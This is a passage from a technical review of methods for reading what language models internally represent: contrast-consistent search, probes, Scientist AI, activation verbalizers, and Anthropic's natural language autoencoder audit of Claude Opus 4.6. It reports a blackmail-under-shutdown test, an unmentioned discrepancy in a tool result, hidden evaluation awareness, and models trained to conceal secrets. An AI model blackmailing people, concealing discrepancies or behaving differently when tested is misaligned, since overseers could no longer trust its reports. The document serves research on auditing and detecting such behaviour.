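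*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that examines a network's internal activations and uses no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, which does not depend on human judgment.

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write each question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the language model's activations on both versions. An obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to turn the activations into a probability that the version is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability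 for "No", the loss on one question is

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" (p⁺) and 0.2 for "No" (p⁻), the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the loss would be 0.25. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example and counts as "yes".

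Probabilities of 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" also give a loss of 0.05, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, although they describe a way to choose one that in principle needs no labels.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on some of the test questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still got 83.8% from UnifiedQA's activations, so in at least that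 model, information about the right answers survived when the output got worse.

### Features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss, so satisfying it is not enough to identify a model's knowledge. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has more than ten words, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, even though the outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

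The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two standard unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well before this change, but their accuracy then fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The standard methods instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

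Real data would not contain such an artificial signal, so the researchers next inserted the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, randomly making it positive or negative for each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt left out Alice's answer to the question at hand, but its examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies, while the two standard methods mostly stayed accurate.

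These results resemble the human simulator, because it is useful for a language model to represent what various people believe, and those beliefs also obey the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not be tracking Alice's beliefs. In the experiment with explicit opinions, a probe could do equally well by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one used earlier.

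The CCS loss may matter little, because the results of CCS mostly agreed with those of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores logical consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an implicit assumption behind CCS, that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the researchers remove the difference between "Yes" and "No". This is sometimes true of ordinary data, which would explain the good results of Burns and colleagues.

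Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, but nobody can supply correct labels for questions that only the network can answer.

### The "quirky" models

Probes trained on labeled easy questions could still be useful if they worked on hard ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this on 96 quirky models, which they made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a known systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 he rejects 68 and accepts 78.

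The researchers trained a probe on prompts with Alice, using the correct labels. This leaves open whether the probe learns to detect the right answer or to predict what the model will output, since the two coincide for Alice. They then applied the probe to prompts with Bob, where the two differ. To measure success, they used the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one:

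gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained and tested with Alice. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between the two. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, they recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The models therefore still represented the right answers while giving Bob's wrong ones.

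Probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on held-out prompts of the kind used in training. This rule requires no labels for the untrustworthy cases.

CCS did worse, recovering 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when it learned from all the prompts, though being able to use them all should be the advantage of a method that doesn't need labels.

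Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without determining the correct ones. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new prompt deviated from the usual pattern. The best versions of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. They did much worse on a few sets of questions where the model had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, so they were probably detecting more than Bob's name.

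This is encouraging evidence that a truthful reading can generalize, but generalizing was easier in this experiment than in the diamond problem. Bob's errors follow simple rules, and the labels on the easy questions were correct. The models were also trained to give the right answers as Alice, so they certainly contained the information. The experiment did not test whether a probe tracks the truth or what a careful but deceived person would believe, which is the difference between the translator and the simulator.

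### Answers the model does not give

The quirky models withheld the right answers because researchers had trained them to. In 2025, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, asked whether ordinary language models also contain factual knowledge that they do not express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers to a question:

knowledge = share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

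The score can be external, such as the probability that the model writes the answer or that it replies "True" when asked to check it. It can also be internal, here the output of a linear probe on the model's activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal measure exceeds the best external one.

One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The researchers paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write them put three pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the model's probability of "True" got five right, and ranking them with the probe got all eight. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

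On roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the probe detected more knowledge than any external score in all three models tested. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

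Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, which is a strong term for a ranking. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" the top score, but that score was only 0.465, meaning the answer was slightly more likely to be wrong than right by the probe's estimate. Training also gives the probe an advantage over the external scores. The researchers limited this advantage by keeping the people, companies and works in the test questions out of the training questions, so the probe could not memorize facts about them.

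A probe might also detect something that has little to do with the particular model, such as how obscure a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, from either its own activations or another model's. On standard tests, the model's own activations were no better. They were better only on questions where the models disagreed, and only when those questions were about facts rather than mathematics. These probes used activations from the question alone, whereas those of Gekhman and colleagues also took in a proposed answer. The result therefore does not refute the earlier one, but it shows that a probe can succeed without detecting information that only that model has.

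The experiments with CCS, quirky models and hidden knowledge are also limited because they check the extracted answers against the truth. If a network firmly represented Sydney as Australia's capital, a method that reported this faithfully would be marked wrong. The tests measure how much correct information researchers can extract, which matches what a network takes to be true only where the network is right.

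### Scientist AI

All of these methods search an existing network for what it takes to be true. Yoshua Bengio instead proposes training a system whose variables are sentences from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea as Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The proposed uses of Scientist AI include research on how to build more capable AI safely.

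In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a more formal account. Many of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. The central component is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given other statements. These statements are its variables, and each is either true or false and written in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

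The training data separate facts from records of what people said. Most text is recorded as a communication act, such as "the manufacturer stated in March that the drug is safe". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements are recorded as facts. "The drug is safe" is therefore a latent variable, meaning a statement whose truth the Predictor has to infer, and the manufacturer's claim is evidence about it.

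Bayes' rule determines how strongly a statement supports what it claims. Suppose a drug has an even chance of being safe, and its manufacturer would call it safe 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. The manufacturer's statement then raises the probability that the drug is safe to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If an independent laboratory would make the same statement 90% of the time for a safe drug and 10% of the time for an unsafe one, its statement alone would raise the probability to 90%. An ordinary language model learns to predict the words in both cases, and nothing in its training distinguishes a claim from a fact.

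For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes further statements that bear on the answer, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor evaluates these and averages over them, and the system can show them to the user. The statements are readable by design, so researchers do not have to describe them afterwards the way they do with neurons. But the probabilities still come from a neural network whose hidden units are no more readable than those of any other network.

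Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the Predictor from shaping its answers to bring about some result. Training must therefore never depend on what happens after someone uses an answer. They aim for honesty, which they define as giving calibrated answers that serve no goal. Such answers can still be wrong if the data are poor. A separate program withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

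To underestimate harm badly enough to cause a disaster, a Predictor would have to make coordinated errors on many questions. There is a proof that training is unlikely to produce such a dangerous Predictor, provided that Predictors with these errors are rare to begin with and that training does not favor them. The proof excludes misuse and honest mistakes. It also defines danger by what one could infer from the data, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

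Much of the system is still a proposal. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that sorts text into facts and communication acts, but give no completed algorithm for it. That step is crucial because the Predictor has to learn what "the diamond is in the vault" means as a statement of fact from data in which people mostly say such things. If it instead learned the meaning "a careful observer would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", it might fit most of the same data, which would bring back the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues require the wider pattern of evidence to determine what a statement means, and their argument for accuracy rests on separate assumptions about this. CCS and labeled probes already run on real models, but only for questions written in advance.

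### What a truth value would add

A description such as "fires on references to diamonds" is a claim about part of a network. A working reporter would instead output the statement that the diamond is gone, which is what the owner needs to know, without anyone having to find the neurons behind the answer.

Methods that search an existing network assume that it contains a single view of the world, separate from its representations of what Alice, Bob or its training text would assert. Results from the quirky models support this assumption for simple questions. But a network could also compute one answer for translation, another for arithmetic and a third for conversation, and there would be no reason to pick one of them over the others as what it takes to be true. Even if the network has a single view, its concepts must correspond closely enough to human ones for a translation to exist.

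Scientist AI avoids the search, but it must assume that training on sorted statements gives those statements their intended meanings. Both approaches also assume that a method that works on questions people can check will work on questions they can't. Researchers can approximate the questions they can't check by training a model to hold information they already know. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that hints at a secret word.

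A network may not use a direction that predicts the truth, just as it may not use an SAE feature. Mallen and colleagues found that the simplest kind of probe, which takes the difference between the average activations on true and false items, produced directions with far more influence on the models' output than those from logistic regression. However, logistic regression on paired prompts recovered more of the gap on hard questions.

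Probes and the Predictor also need someone to supply the statement they evaluate, so they help little when nobody thinks to ask whether the camera is working. Activation verbalizers are meant to remove that requirement by generating their own sentences about a model's activations.

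## Translating activations into sentences

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in sentences. The earliest versions needed no training, because a language model can already summarize a message in its prompt. If researchers replace the message with an activation, the model may summarize the activation instead.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

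In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) gave the chat version of Llama 2 70B a prompt about summarizing a message, with placeholder tokens in place of the message. At the third layer, they replaced the placeholders' vectors with a vector from another run of the same model, then let the model write. In one test, the vector came from a description of a text-based game, and the prompt asked which of two states an object was in. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer the vector came from. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

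Some of the output follows from the model's own earlier words. After writing "Mount Everest", it may add "is a popular tourist attraction" even if the activation contains nothing about tourism. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word:

relevance = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words)

If "Mount" has a probability of 0.6 with the activation and 0.001 without it, the score is about 0.6, and the word probably comes from the activation. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.78 without it, the score is only 0.02.

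Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a more general version in which the experimenter can choose the second prompt and the layer, and can even use a different model. They used it to follow how a model processes the last token of "Alexander the Great". The first readouts were about Great Britain, later ones were about the Great Depression, and Alexander appeared only after that.

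They also point out that the layers after the insertion can add information. If an experimenter inserts the activation for "France" in place of X in the prompt "The capital of X is" and the model writes "Paris", the activation may have contained the capital, or it may have contained only the country and the later layers supplied the capital.

### Training a model to read activations

A language model does not normally receive vectors from its middle layers as input, so untrained verbalizers are often unreliable. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a verbalizer on questions with known answers. In their example, they instruct a model to be a pirate, ask it what color the sky is, and record its activations. A copy of the model receives the activations with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and learns to answer "Like a pirate". For some of the training, they left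 out the activations on the instruction, so the copy had to find traces of it in the activations on the sky question instead of reading off the word "pirate". On a test of extracting facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, the trained verbalizer beat linear probes by an average of 32 percentage points.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracles on about a million more varied examples. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the training data. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When it was wrong, it usually gave no warning, because its training had not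 taught it to express uncertainty.

The questions can also lead to misleading answers. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as a Russian speaker can give a plausible answer without relying on the activation. Like probes, oracles reveal only what someone thinks to look for.

### The natural language autoencoder

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic present a verbalizer that needs no questions. They train it together with a second language model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a readout of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the readout and is trained to rebuild the activation. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the list of feature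 activations.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this truncated model produces the vector for a prompt containing a readout, not the vector for the original text. A learned matrix and a constant offset convert the prompt's vector into the original text's vector.

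An untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it and the reconstructor on summaries. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

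Further training then uses no summaries. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the model under study on ordinary text and collect activations from one layer.
2. Have the verbalizer write readouts of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each readout into a vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it.
5. Adjust the verbalizer to make readouts with small distances more likely.

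The last step trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, because a gradient cannot pass through a choice of words. The reward is the negative squared distance, and a penalty discourages large changes in how the verbalizer writes.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance to the reconstruction) / (average squared distance to the mean activation)

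Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their mean is (0.6, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.64 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.96, −0.28) for the second, the squared errors are 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and 0.36² + 0.52² = 0.40. Their average is 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64, or about 0.63. Always guessing the mean would give an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1.

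The training on summaries typically brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The reconstructions therefore still lack at least a fifth of the variation in the activations.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The reward depends only on the reconstructed vector, so the readout does not have to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some verbalizers eventually wrote garbled text while the FVE rose.

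A verbalizer and reconstructor can also use fluent text as a code. The verbalizer could write "the text mentions King Sejong" for every passage about farming and "the text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about trade. If the reconstructor learned the same code, it would produce a good reconstruction from false sentences. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data whose true content the researchers knew exactly. Verbalizers and reconstructors that trained together consistently developed codes in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

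Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by changing the readouts before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the readouts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against codes made of false statements, because a false statement about King Sejong keeps its meaning when translated into French.

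A readout can also identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's readouts identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to the paper, Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the two models worked together, not that the descriptions were good. If only one of the 1,000 activations comes from a text about Korean history, a readout that mentions the wrong Korean king will still identify it. Linear probes also classified the same activations better than Chalnev's verbalizer did.

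The reward also favors a readout that matches what the network represents, even when that is false. If an activation represents Sydney as Australia's capital, a readout that named Canberra would make the reconstruction worse. The reward does not require the readout to distinguish what the network represents as true from what it predicts the next speaker will say, so the problem of the two reporters remains.

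### Tests on three Claude models

Training does not directly reward informative readouts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they became more informative anyway. They trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. They then devised five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context.

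Results improved with training in all three models, though sometimes only a little. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on the classification test rose from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability came from the initial training on summaries. This autoencoder also had the lowest FVE but the best results on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, but FVE is clearly not a substitute for testing the content of the readouts.

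Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that readouts convey some of what is in the text, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

The readouts also contained many invented details. After the model read a line of verse about a man and a carrot, one readout quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 extract each readout's claims about the text and check them. Claims about the general subject were more accurate than those about names or quotations. One readout for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that concerns Korean history but was not mentioned in the passage.

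The rate of false claims was substantial and hardly changed during training. Claims that recurred in the readouts of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers trusted repeated themes more than single statements. Deleting a true claim from a readout harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also reports inaccurate readouts and proposes training verbalizers on preferences between readouts to reduce the errors.

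All of these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what Claude suspects or plans can't be checked this way, and they may have a different error rate, which nobody has measured.

### Case studies from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoder when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The researchers also tried it on a model with a planted motive, but in the audit they did not know the answers in advance and had to check the readouts by other means.

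Researchers investigated early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, where the model answered in Russian, the readouts described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations that each ended in a different language, the readouts repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

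This suggested that the training data might contain prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The researchers looked for such data and found it, which is strong support because the readouts had led to a specific prediction about something outside the model. The comparison of languages is weaker evidence because the switch had occurred in all five conversations. It would help to know how often the readouts mention a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

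The Russian case also shows that what a model represents can differ from what is true. The readouts could be accurate in describing the model as representing the user as Russian, even if the user had never spoken Russian.

A second investigation examined misreported tool results. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's.

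To check this, the researchers traced the effects of SAE features on the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's result did. This supports the explanation of where 491 came from. Some readouts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The feature analysis did not test that interpretation, which still depends on the readouts.

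### Editing a readout to steer the model

The reconstructor provides another way to test a readout. An experimenter changes a few words of the readout, passes the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and subtracts one result from the other to get a steering vector for the edit. If the readout describes something the model uses, adding this vector should change the model's behavior to match the edit.

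Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". Readouts from the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the readout, made matching edits, and used the edited text to steer the model, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though steering worked only about half the time. The steering vector might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan.

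Another experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readouts and steered the model with the difference at a single prompt token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random steering vector, although the edit did not mention any odd number. But the behavior itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

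### Signs that Claude recognized a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognizes them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude will blackmail the engineer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was artificial. But a readout of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

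To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had a grading model check their readouts for references to an evaluation. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if at least one readout contained such a reference. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 readouts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

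These percentages depend on the number of tokens examined. If a share p of readouts mentioned a test, and those readouts were spread evenly, the share of conversations counted would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. The result would reach 16% if only about one readout in 290 mentioned a test. The figures are useful for comparing sets of conversations, but they do not show how strongly or how often Claude represents a situation as a test.

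Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes itself to be in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of these Claude never mentioned a test. It flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- They steered Claude toward or away from representing a test, using a vector made from prompts that did or did not say that testing was under way. The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
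- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on each, although several of the differences were within the range of chance.

The measure also missed some cases. On the blackmail test, Claude's output mentioned a test more often than the readouts did. Even readouts from tokens right next to such a mention did not reflect it.

These checks are good evidence that the readouts respond to something connected with testing, but it is less clear that they detect a belief. One readout counted as aware describes the text as "consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize a familiar benchmark's format, as it would recognize a sonnet, without representing anything about who is watching or why. Making the prompts more realistic would reduce such recognition too. To distinguish recognition from belief, researchers would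 have to show that the representation changes how Claude behaves in the test.

### The input text or the verbalizer's own knowledge

The verbalizer might also have formed the suspicion itself. If an activation reveals that the text is about an engineer, an affair and a threatened shutdown, a verbalizer that began as a copy of Claude may find the story contrived, whether or not the original model did. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in earlier verbalizers. Privileged information here means what one can learn from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

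Li and colleagues first repeated a test of fact extraction from the earlier work, using two models with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the target model reads about a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. They also gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without any activations. With Llama 3.1, this copy and the LatentQA verbalizer each answered 64% of the questions correctly, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral, the copy answered 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LatentQA's advantage over linear probes on such tasks therefore doesn't show that it extracts information beyond what is in the text.

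To test whether the activations contain enough to recover the text, they then trained a model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. This method matched the LatentQA verbalizer on most of the tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists such text recovery as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

The next experiment used facts that only the target model had learned. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each of them a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fit what someone might guess from the name. In the second, the researchers shuffled them. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The verbalizers did not train on any of the biographies. The accuracy for the country was:

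| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer scored 72% when the name gave the country away, but it was almost always wrong when the name no longer did (second row). On activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, verbalizers agreed better with the original attributes than with the ones the model had learned. They were apparently recovering the name and guessing the rest.

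Li and colleagues also reversed the setup, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. The LatentQA verbalizer's answers then matched those facts 27% of the time on average, although the target could not have known them. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain part of this figure, but probably not all.

Verbalizers fail on unfamiliar facts partly because the target's activations may not contain them. A target can learn a person's favorite food without representing it every time it reads the person's name. In a related experiment with made-up people, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was right only 25% of the time on average. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about missing facts in reply to an earlier version of the study. On their own set of shuffled biographies, their oracles for three open models named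 about 14% of the attributes correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. Neither the text nor the oracle's training contained these facts, so some of the correct answers probably came from the activations. But 14% is too low to rely on a single answer.

Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, and their models were much smaller than Claude. But the same doubt applies, because the verbalizer starts with nearly the same knowledge as the model it reads. The Russian case holds up fairly well, since the readouts mentioned Russian before an ordinary reader would have had any reason to. The verbalizer could still have shared the model's quirk if it came from a checkpoint trained on the same faulty data. The signs of test awareness are more open to this doubt, because the scenario itself contains much of the evidence that it is artificial.

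Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that an activation doesn't encode. They suggest that it has less opportunity to do so than a model that sees the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation. A more direct check would be to have a second model reconstruct the text from the same activation and judge whether it looks like a test. If the second model's output mentioned a possible test as often as the readouts did, the readouts would not be evidence of what Claude represented.

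### Whether an influence changed the answer

An auditor may need to know what made a model answer as it did, as well as what the model represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested two of the smaller autoencoders that Anthropic released, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood published this informal test in a personal newsletter, and Claude Code implemented and ran the experiments.

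Sood asked each model survey questions twice, once plainly and once with pressure toward a particular answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. The model counted as swayed if it switched to the suggested answer. The autoencoder read the last token of the prompt with the pressure, just before the model answered. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words of the readouts. Its headline AUROC was 0.992 for the answer the model was about to give and 0.814 for the direction of the pressure, but only 0.601 for whether the model was swayed, where guessing would score 0.5.

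The last question is harder because it depends on what the model would have output without the pressure, and the model has no obvious need to represent that. But linear probes on the activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher than the readouts, so the activations did contain some relevant information. On one set of questions, a probe that used a single dimension scored 0.765 and the readouts scored 0.577. The probe might have detected something related, such as the model's uncertainty, and the word-based classifier might have missed subtle statements in the readouts. On another dataset, the readouts scored between 0.829 and 0.920, but the dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have benefited from similar wording.

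Sood also added to each readout a sentence correctly stating whether the pressure had swayed the model, then passed the result to the reconstructor. The reconstruction was no better than with a sentence stating the opposite. If that holds more generally, the verbalizer gains no reward for correctly reporting whether an influence worked, and longer training on the same objective would not change that.

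## Both routes tested on models with a planted secret

Sood could tell whether an influence had changed a model's answer by running the model with and without it. An audit for a hidden motive has no such check, because nobody knows what the model is hiding or whether it is hiding anything. Researchers therefore plant a secret by training a model to hold a particular fact or pursue a particular aim. They don't tell the auditor what the secret is, and they score the auditor's answer. They can then test every method on the same model against the same correct answer, and remove one tool at a time to see what difference it makes. Case studies like those from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 don't allow these comparisons, and researchers choose which cases to present.

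Testing on models with a planted secret makes the audit too easy, because the auditor knows there is something to find and isn't penalized for false alarms on models without a secret. Suppose an auditor finds the hidden aim in 15% of the models that have one and wrongly reports one in 5% of the models that don't. A test that used only models with planted secrets would measure the first rate but not the second. If one model in 100 had a hidden aim, then among 10,000 models the auditor would find 15 real cases and report 495 false ones.

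The secrets are also narrow, and researchers usually add them through brief extra training. A motive that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave fainter traces, and there might be no single word or document that reveals it.

### A secret word

Cywiński and colleagues based their test on the party game Taboo. They made 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without stating it. A more capable model wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks for hints or makes wrong guesses. The secret word doesn't appear in these conversations or in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. It also learns never to confirm a guess, even a correct one.

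The researchers first tried methods that use only the model's output, and counted a success if at least one of ten attempts produced the word. Asking for the word never worked. Prompts that another model had designed to trick the model into revealing it succeeded 17.5% of the time. The researchers also started the model's reply with phrases such as "My secret word is" and let the model finish. This worked for 15% of the models at the start of a conversation, but for 70% after three turns of the game. The best method, in which another model (Gemma 3 12B) read the hints and guessed, found 95% of the words.

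The first internal method was the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. While one model gave hints about "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37. Such peaks often came at tokens like "a" or "the", where a noun could follow. Cywiński and colleagues turned this into an automatic method:

score of a word = average of P(word | layer 32) over all tokens in the reply

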